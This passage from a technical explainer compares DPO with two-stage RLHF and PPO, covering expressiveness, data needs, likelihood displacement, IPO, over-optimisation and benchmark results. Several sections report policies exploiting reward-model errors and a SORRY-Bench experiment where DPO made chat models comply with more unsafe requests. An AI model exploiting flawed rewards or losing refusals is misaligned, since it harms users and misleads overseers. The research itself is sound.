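The result reverses if the reward model is limited instead of the policy. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model has to score the third answer halfway between the other two. Its best fit to the labels gives all three answers the same score. The second stage then has only the KL penalty to optimise, so it returns the reference model. DPO doesn't use this reward model, and its unrestricted policy reduces the bad answer's probability to about three in a million.

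When both networks are too weak, DPO and the two-stage method produce the same policy if the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the policy's implicit reward, because both then fit the same function to the same labels. Online DPO can beat both in this case. With true rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and the same one-number policy, ordinary DPO and the two-stage method stop at $x\approx1.5$, which gives the best answer a probability of 0.59. Online DPO reaches $x=4$, which gives it 0.87. As online DPO trains, its policy samples the second answer less often, so the comparisons between the second and third answers, which kept $x$ low, become rare. The two-stage method here trains its reward model once, on answers from the reference model, so it doesn't get fresh labels.

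In the remaining cases either method can win, but some of the examples that show this are weak evidence about practice. In one, the two-stage method wins with a reward model that can express only a single, incorrect reward function. That function prefers one of two equally good answers, which happens to move the policy in a useful direction. In another, a more flexible reward model makes the two-stage method overshoot and lose to DPO, but the difference in value is about five millionths of a point.

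Shi and colleagues think the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too weak to represent its target. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a policy has to choose each token in turn. The right probability for a token depends on the rewards of all the answers that could follow, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write them. This makes the policy's target more complicated, and may explain why developers can use small reward models, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. But a small reward model may be too weak to represent the true reward, which would favour DPO.

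They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward so they could measure real quality. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The two-stage method beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, probably because the reward model was weaker than the policy. The results match the theory, but the models are small and freezing layers is an artificial way to limit them.

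### How many preference pairs does each method need?

Real datasets are finite, and Shi and colleagues show that the two methods can then perform differently even if both networks are adequate. In their example, the model writes two tokens. Each token has $d$ numerical features, but the reward for the first token is sparse, meaning that it depends on only $k$ of them, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The dataset contains $n$ preference pairs, and the error is the average squared difference between the true and learned reward gaps on those pairs.

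When only $k$ of $d$ features matter, the error of reward learning from $n$ preference pairs can be as low as the order of $k\log d/n$, while the error of DPO is at least of the order of $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs for the same accuracy, ignoring constant factors.

DPO needs more data because the best probability for the first token depends on both that token's reward and the value of the second tokens that could follow it. That value depends on the reference model and can involve all $d$ features, even though the reward involves only a few. A reward model doesn't have to learn this value, so it can use the fact that most features are irrelevant to the reward.

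The practical advantage is probably smaller than 14 to 1. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a fine-tuned reward model can work well with 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, the ratio would be between about 1.6 to 1 and 2.9 to 1.

The lower error also depends on how developers fit the reward model. The $k\log d/n$ result requires limiting the number of features the model uses, and finding the best small set among thousands is usually infeasible. For a practical method that penalises large weights, the paper guarantees only an error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which falls more slowly as data accumulate. The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and at that size the practical method's guarantee is no better than $d/n$. Standard reward-model training uses neither technique, so the theorem shows that reward learning can exploit sparsity,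 but not that ordinary two-stage RLHF does. Its proof also doesn't cover answers of three or more tokens.

Shi and colleagues' experiments provide more direct evidence. They trained reward models and DPO policies from the same GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, with one set of labels for overall quality and another for safety. The explicit reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards on both as the number of pairs fell. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend on exact wording, which may also partly explain this result.

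### How clean data can make the policy worse

In Shi and colleagues' example with a weak policy, DPO left the reference model unchanged. Gopalan and colleagues show that it can also make the model worse. They describe DPO as a projection. Imagine every possible reward function as a point in space. The implicit rewards that the policy can express form a surface in this space, and DPO picks the point on the surface closest to the true reward $r^*$:

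$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{r^*}(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{r}(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the surface, $p_r$ is the preference probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives for the reward $r$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between two such probabilities. $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares the answers $y$ and $y'$. If the true reward is on the surface, DPO finds it whatever the counts are, provided the data compare enough of the answers. If the true reward is not on the surface, the counts determine which point on it is closest, so the result depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

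In their example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. The second answer is best, so $\theta$ should be negative.

Now suppose that 50 comparisons out of 60 are between answers 1 and 3, with 5 for each of the other pairs. Answer 1 should beat answer 3 in 73% of comparisons. The policy can only reproduce this by raising $\theta$, which also makes answer 2 less likely. The few comparisons that involve answer 2 favour a lower $\theta$, but they have too little weight. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest at $\theta=0.40$:

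| Policy | Answer 1 (reward 2) | Answer 2 (reward 3) | Answer 3 (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly comparing answers 1 and 3 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| Two-stage method with the correct reward | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO favours the second-best answer and lowers the average reward below the reference model's. The labels contain only the variation that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, not mistakes. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the policy depends only on those proportions.

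A reward model that can give each answer its own score fits all three comparisons exactly, so the proportions don't affect it. The second stage then improves the average reward even though the policy still has only one parameter. Having two stages helps here only because the reward model is more flexible than the policy. A reward model with the same restriction as the policy would make the same mistake as DPO, as Shi and colleagues' result for matching networks implies.

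A policy with one parameter is an extreme case. Large language models can fit far more complicated patterns, and nobody has measured how far the true reward usually lies from the set of rewards they can express. The example shows that clean labels and unlimited data don't guarantee an improvement, but developers can't use it to estimate how often failures occur.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each answer in the dataset. The corrections account for the part of the labels that the policy can't express, so that it doesn't distort the policy. The loss is

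$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})+\delta_{w,i}-\delta_{l,i}\big)+\lambda\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\delta_{w,i}\,g_{w,i}+\delta_{l,i}\,g_{l,i}\big)\Big\|^2$$

where $\delta_{w,i}$ and $\delta_{l,i}$ are the corrections for the chosen and rejected answers in pair $i$. The vectors $g_{w,i}$ and $g_{l,i}$ are the gradients of those answers' log-probabilities under the reference model, or the directions in which the weights would have to change to make each answer more likely.

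Without the second term, the corrections could fit every label by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. The penalty restricts them to patterns that, if they were rewards, would give the policy no reason to move. In the three-answer example, this means that answers 1 and 2 must have equal corrections, because the policy can only trade one against the other. The true rewards then split into two parts:

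$$(2,\,3,\,1)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(2.5,\,2.5,\,1)$$

When β = 1, the policy can express the first part by setting $\theta=-0.5$, and the corrections account for the second part. Their sum matches the true rewards exactly, so the loss has the same minimum whether the dataset contains five or fifty comparisons of a given pair.

This policy has an average reward of about 2.20, better than DPO's 1.90 but below the two-stage method's 2.42. It falls short because AuxDPO approximates the surface of implicit rewards as flat near the reference model, which is accurate only when β is large and the policy stays close to that model. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO finds the two-stage solution in the limit of large β, but β = 1 is too small for that result to apply in this example.

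In their experiments on language models, AuxDPO did better than DPO. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model scored 25.4%. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the DPO model scored 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. After training on preference pairs made from MMLU-Pro's own questions, the DPO model scored 46.6% and the AuxDPO model 52.0%. Two other variants of DPO, IPO and DPOP, scored between the two in both settings.

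AuxDPO also beat DPO on two smaller models and on a second benchmark, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one of these tests. When the researchers trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights, AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was again large, as the theory predicts for less flexible policies. But the comparison didn't include a reward model with PPO, so it doesn't show whether AuxDPO matches the two-stage method on real language models. The corrections might also help for another reason, such as by absorbing noisy labels. AuxDPO also takes more computation than DPO, because the penalty needs gradients from the reference model.

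### Does the reference model have to be right already?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the derivation relies on a different, unstated assumption. They claim that the two methods are equivalent only if the best policy gives every chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, the chosen answer's true reward is one point higher, and β is 0.5. The best policy improves the chosen answer's odds by a factor of $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4, so the rejected answer is still about 135 times as likely.

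But DPO has the same solution. With enough data, its loss is lowest when the gap between the implicit rewards equals the true gap of one point, which again improves the odds by a factor of 7.4. The substitution in the derivation is an algebraic identity, so it holds whichever answer is more likely. Yang and colleagues note that RLHF also prefers the rejected answer in such cases, and they call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The behaviour they criticise therefore comes from the objective that both methods share.

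They also argue that DPO's gradient is small when the reference model is badly wrong. At the start of training, however, every pair has the same weight of 0.5, whichever answer the reference model prefers. The weight can shrink before the chosen answer overtakes the rejected one, which slows training. Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds a constraint to make the chosen answer more likely in absolute terms, and they report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. Raising the chosen answer's absolute probability could be a better goal for some applications, but it differs from the goal that DPO and two-stage RLHF share.

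### Answers that nobody compared

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) make another argument against equivalence. This one applies even if the networks can represent anything. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the policies PPO could produce from a given dataset are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss, so DPO allows every solution that PPO does and some others.

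The first half of the proof follows from the algebra behind DPO. If PPO produces a policy from a reward model with the lowest possible loss, the policy's implicit reward is equivalent to the reward model's score, so the policy also has the lowest possible DPO loss. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove the danger of exploiting its errors. If PPO can produce a bad policy because the reward model overrates some kind of answer, that policy is also a solution for DPO.

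For the second half, Xu and colleagues give a counterexample with three answers. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of 0.5 each and never produces $y_3$. In the dataset's only comparison, $y_1$ beats $y_2$. If the policy gives these two answers the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero whenever $b=0$, regardless of the probability of $y_3$. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore fits the data perfectly, although it mostly produces an answer that nobody has evaluated. PPO can't reach this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for any answer that the reference model never gives.

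The counterexample requires that probability to be exactly zero. A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero, so every answer also has a probability above zero unless the computer rounds it to zero. Rafailov and colleagues' Theorem 1 also assumes that every answer has a probability above zero, so the counterexample lies outside the conditions under which they claimed equivalence.

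If the reference model gives $y_3$ even a small probability, the two sets become the same. Suppose the probability is 0.001 and β is 0.1. PPO would produce the bad policy if the reward model scored $y_3$ about 0.84 points above $y_1$, which is consistent with the data because no comparison involves $y_3$. More generally, the implicit reward of any DPO solution fits the labels as well as a reward model can, so an unrestricted reward model could have learned it, and the second stage would then have returned the same policy.

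The two methods still differ in which of these solutions training is likely to reach. In the two-stage method, a rare answer becomes common only if the reward model overrates it by enough to overcome the KL penalty. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were $10^{-40}$, the error would have to be about 9.4 points instead of 0.84. A reward model that scored $y_3$ no higher than $y_1$ would leave it rare. PPO also samples answers from the current policy, so it applies the penalty to $y_3$ as soon as the policy starts to produce it. DPO computes its loss only on the answers in the dataset, so an increase in the probability of $y_3$ doesn't directly affect the loss.

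Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, using a dataset that covered only some of the prompt-answer pairs. Both the reward model and DPO overrated some answers that were missing from the data. The KL penalty kept those answers unlikely under PPO, while DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 under the reference model to 0.23. The problem is tiny, but it shows that DPO can shift probability to unseen answers even when their reference probability is not zero.

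## Why can DPO make the preferred answer less likely?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls proportionally more. In Xu and colleagues' small experiment, DPO moved probability to an answer that appeared in none of the comparisons. That probability has to come from other answers, often including the chosen one.

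Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and rejected answers a probability of 0.40 each, and all other answers share the remaining 0.20. With β = 1, two very different policies have the same loss:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.095 |
| Policy B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.095 |

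Both policies make the chosen answer ten times as likely as the rejected one, but policy B rarely produces either. In the example from Gopalan and colleagues, the problem required a policy that was too weak, whereas here it arises even though every probability is freely adjustable. The loss doesn't constrain the pair's combined probability. If that total had to stay at 0.80, the only policy with this loss value would give the chosen answer a probability of 0.73 and the rejected one 0.07. *C2-DPO* (2025) adds constraints of this kind to the loss.

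The same thing happens in real training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks GPT-2 Medium over a thousand passes through 100 preference pairs. The average log-probability fell from −247.2 to −308.3 for the chosen answers and from −258.9 to −436.9 for the rejected ones. The gap grew from 11.7 nats to 128.6, so the loss improved throughout. A thousand passes is far more than developers normally use, but the effect also appears in runs of ordinary length.

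### Where the probability goes

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, for a few passes over Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.9 nats and that of the rejected answers by 26.4, while that of the model's own most likely output rose by 5.9. The log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.6 nats, although they were not in any of the comparisons.

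Ren and Sutherland named this concentration the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025). It comes from the softmax, which turns the model's scores for the next token into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last belongs to the rejected answer. A gradient step against that token lowers its score and raises each other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. After a step of size one, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token had little probability to lose, so most of the top token's gain came from the two in the middle.

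DPO's push in favour of the chosen token would cancel these side effects on the other scores if both tokens were candidates at the same position. But after the two answers diverge, the model predicts their later tokens in different contexts, so in the rejected answer's contexts DPO only pushes against the rejected tokens. Because the network uses the same weights in every context, this can also lower the probability of a chosen answer with similar content.

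The output that gains probability may not be a good one. In a small test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that DPO raised the probability of both the chosen answers and the model's initial top answer, which was not a preferred one.

Mouiche and Bahi's remedy, Gate-DPO, reduces the rejected answer's contribution to the loss once the model gives that answer a low probability. In the same test on Pythia-410M, the log-probability of chosen answers rose by 1.2 nats, and that of unrelated answers fell by only 1.4. The margin between chosen and rejected answers grew by 8.5 nats instead of 14.5, so a larger margin does not always mean better training.

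The DPO loss isn't guaranteed to prevent such shifts, even though it is derived from a second-stage objective whose KL penalty covers every possible answer and should therefore do so. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* by deriving exactly the same loss from a version of that objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset.

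The two objectives can have very different solutions. If $t$ is an answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, its contribution to the penalty is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,t\log t$. This is lowest at $t=1/e$, where the answer is only about 37% as likely as under the reference model. When the penalty covers all answers, they can't all shrink to that level, because their probabilities must add up to one. When it covers only the two in a pair, both can shrink, and the probability they lose can move to other answers without any penalty. The best policy for the modified objective gives both answers at most $1/e$ of their reference probability if some unseen answer has at least as high a reward. The proof doesn't show which objective's solution training will approach.

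Pipano and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. DPO's win rate against the original model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Their alternative, SquaredPO, replaces $t\log t$ with $\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. Its win rate stayed close to 51%, so it prevented the decline but hardly improved on the original model.

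### When the two answers are too similar

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability while the loss improves. They call the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest tests used one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but variants such as "yes" became more likely, which is harmless. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely.

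This can happen because a language model scores each token by multiplying a vector for the context by a vector for the token. Training on this pair moves the context vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose each token's vector were a single number for how negative the word is, with 1 for "No", 1.5 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The difference is −0.5, and adding this to the context vector changes the three scores by −0.5, −0.75 and +0.5. The loss falls because "No" has gained on "Never", even though "Yes" has gained most.

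For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

In one experiment, models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, and the groups differed in score. Training lowered the log-probability of the chosen answers more in groups with higher scores, and raised it in groups with low scores.

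Pal and colleagues had proposed a simpler explanation earlier in 2024, based on pairs that differ by only a few tokens, such as two calculations with one different digit. The tokens before the difference are identical, so they cancel in the loss. After the difference, both answers may continue with the same words in almost the same context. Making those words less likely in the rejected answer also makes them less likely in the chosen one. Their method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

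In Razin and colleagues' experiments on UltraFeedback, the number of differing tokens didn't predict displacement. But UltraFeedback's answers come from different models and rarely share long passages, so this is weak evidence about nearly identical answers in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO reduced performance on mathematics and reasoning. Few answers to these problems are correct, so the probability that the preferred answer loses is likely to go to wrong ones.

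Displacement did the most harm in Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, which was meant to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and an automatic judge marked refusals as better. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. In those cases, a reward model chose the preferred answer.

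After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma 2B IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals of held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training had made one refusal less likely in order to favour another, and much of the lost probability went to answers that complied. The models had written the refusals used in training themselves, so using a model's own answers doesn't reliably prevent displacement.

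Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly makes the chosen answer more likely, also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more than the added term did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also used such a term and reported little decline in the chosen answers' likelihood, but didn't test the same loss without it. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often worked well for general instruction following, where displacement may usually be benign.

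### When one answer always wins

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified a separate problem that can occur even if the chosen answer gains probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between two answers grows as the preference becomes more certain, and reaches 4.6 points when one answer wins 99% of the time. If one answer always wins, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The best policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, however large β is, because no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward gap.

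People rarely all prefer the same answer, but most datasets contain only one label per pair, so the preferred answer has won 100% of the recorded comparisons. Even with three labels per pair, an answer that 80% of people prefer would win all three about half the time.

A reward model trained on the same labels also fits them best when the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage RLHF is more robust because developers regularise the reward model, and in practice it underfits. Its scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty still restrains the policy during PPO. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early can help.

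Their alternative, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), replaces the reward with the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn one. This can't exceed one, so the best gap is always finite. Leaving out a constant factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

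IPO's loss has a fixed target gap of $1/(2\beta)$ nats, or 5 nats at β = 0.1, and penalises the policy for exceeding it. DPO's loss has no such target, so training would keep widening the gap. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the first is always preferred, the best IPO policy gives the first a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. The best DPO policy gives it a probability of 1 at both values of β.

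Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible answers. IPO's loss depends on the same gap as DPO's, so it doesn't determine how likely either answer should be. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too, but its fixed target does seem to limit the drop. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 1.0 nat under IPO, compared with 11.9 under DPO.

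### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation also occurs with DPO, IPO and SLiC, which have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

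As the models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO, and the larger models were less prone to it than the smallest. Win rates fitted the formula $d(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The same formula describes over-optimisation against a reward model.

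Developers can't easily detect the decline from training statistics. DPO's loss and the accuracy of its implicit reward had little relationship to the win rate. Penalizing length didn't remove the problem, though longer answers are a common symptom.

The cause probably differs from the one in two-stage RLHF, because DPO's loss leaves the probabilities of unseen answers undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences, and all three methods they tested moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

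However, some fall in the chosen answers' likelihood is expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers first, so these answers resemble its own samples. Over the reference model's samples, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so it starts at zero and is negative once the policy differs from the reference model. In the summarisation experiments, win rates improved during the first part of this fall and dropped only later, so a falling likelihood alone does not show that a run has failed.

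### Restoring the missing part of the loss

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, traced the problem to the way DPO estimates its loss from data. For one pair, where $z$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log\sigma(z)=-\frac{z}{2}+\frac12\big[-\log\sigma(z)-\log\sigma(-z)\big]$$

The first part, the optimizer, favours a larger margin. The second part, the regularizer, is lowest at $z=0$ and doesn't depend on which answer won. When answers come from a distribution $\mu$, the loss has the same gradient as

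$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal B(\tfrac12)\,\big\|\,\mathcal B(\sigma(\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')))\big)\Big]$$

where $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a random answer, minus one half, and $\mathcal B(p)$ is a coin toss with probability $p$ of heads. The optimizer makes answers with positive $s(y)$ more likely and the others less likely. The regularizer pulls the implicit rewards of all answers towards one another.

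The regularizer needs no labels, so in principle it could cover every possible answer. It would then be zero only if the policy matched the reference model. Standard DPO computes it only on labelled pairs, where it depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so both answers can become less likely together. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination.

The full regularizer provably removes it, provided the policy can be any distribution and the loss has a minimum. At that minimum, the probabilities of all unseen answers have changed by the same factor. Answers with a positive score have changed by a larger factor, and those with a negative score by a smaller one.

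The regularizer can't be computed over every answer, so their method, PRO, combines all unseen answers into one. The probability of this combined answer is one minus the total for the labelled answers, so calculating it requires no new samples. For preference pairs, PRO amounts to DPO with extra comparisons in which each labelled answer ties with the combined one. In the opening example, the regularizer for these ties would be 0.32 under policy A and 2.70 under policy B, before any weighting, so the two policies would no longer have equal losses. PRO still can't control how probability is distributed among the unseen answers.

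When Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's data, DPO's answers became much longer during training and its win rate fell, while PRO's results stayed steady. On Mistral-7B, PRO scored 29.0 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and DPO scored 19.2. The two methods scored within two points of each other on AlpacaEval 2 and three multiple-choice benchmarks. These were the best scores for each method across several values of β. Preventing displacement may not improve a model overall. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants significantly outperformed the original.

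## Which has produced better models, DPO or PPO?

Neither method has consistently produced better models. DPO did better in the 2023 paper that introduced it. A year later, researchers who carefully tuned PPO reported that PPO did better, and another group that gave both methods the same data found PPO ahead by less than a point. Reinforcement learning has had larger leads over DPO in mathematics and programming, but in most of those tests the reward came from automatic checks of the answers rather than a reward model trained on preferences. DPO usually takes much less computation.

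### The first results

Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the simplest task, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and an automatic sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Over a range of settings, DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO received the classifier's own scores. Errors in a reward model can't explain that result, so PPO must have optimised the reward less effectively.

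In the second task, both methods were used to train the same fine-tuned GPT-J model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model always picks its most likely next token. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base GPT-J model, while DPO's was much steadier. DPO also had a higher win rate than PPO, 36% to 26%, on news articles, which neither model had trained on.

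Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58% of 272 direct comparisons, with a margin of error of about six points. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important information better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it generally matched human choices better, but DPO's lead isn't large, since it disappears under the first prompt.

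The third task, dialogue, had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model trained on Anthropic's data, but found no prompt or temperature with which it beat an untuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this compute-heavy procedure, which is a good result for DPO but little evidence of how a properly trained PPO model would have performed.

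### Three settings that changed PPO's results

Xu and colleagues asked why PPO did poorly in academic tests when companies had used it for their most successful chatbots. They started with an ordinary PPO implementation and a batch size of 64, and found three changes that mattered:

- **Advantage normalisation** rescales the advantages in a batch to a standard range, so that unusually large or small rewards don't produce erratic updates.
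- **Larger batches** average each update over more answers.
- **A moving reference model** slowly follows the policy, as an exponential moving average of its weights. The KL penalty then doesn't hold the policy so close to the original SFT model.

The changes were added one at a time. The dialogue model was Llama 2 7B, scored by a reward model that was not used in training. The programming model was CodeLlama 34B, tested on APPS, a collection of problems with test cases. The percentages are the share of problems solved within five attempts.

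| | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The three changes to PPO made little difference in dialogue. In programming, ordinary PPO more than halved the model's score on introductory problems, while PPO with all three changes improved it. Testing only ordinary PPO would therefore have suggested that PPO damages programming ability. The moving reference model also changes the objective, because the penalty no longer measures the distance from a fixed model, so this version of PPO is not quite solving the same problem as DPO.

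With these settings, PPO beat DPO on every task in the paper, including one that combined helpfulness and safety. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead was smaller, 36% to 28%, against iterative DPO, which trains on new pairs of answers that the model writes and a reward model labels.

The largest gap was on CodeContests, a harder set of programming competition problems. Each model generated 1,000 programs per problem, which were run on the public tests, and 10 were then submitted for hidden tests. The PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the SFT model, 3.2% for iterative DPO and 0% for DPO. AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, solved 16.4%.

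This result is weaker evidence about preference training than it looks. PPO's reward came from running the programs on tests, not from a learned reward model. DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. After one pass through the data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code, which suggests that training had broken it. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since programming problems, like mathematical ones, have few correct answers, but the paper didn't test this. The paper also tuned PPO's training settings but varied only the data and the starting model for DPO, so a better-tuned DPO run might have avoided the collapse.

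Iterative DPO had access to the same test cases but still did worse than the SFT model on APPS at all three model sizes. PPO improved relative to the SFT model as model size increased. It scored slightly lower at 7 billion parameters (29.4% against 30.0% on introductory problems), 2.7 points higher at 13 billion and 5.8 points higher at 34 billion.

Tuning may also explain why a much larger benchmark had the opposite result. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs at Google, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and the same search over three settings for each algorithm. On summarisation and on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO's answers beat the SFT model's 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the task and the judge. PPO's did so 54% to 59% of the time. But the search for PPO covered the learning rate,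 the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, and none of the three changes that Xu and colleagues had found important.

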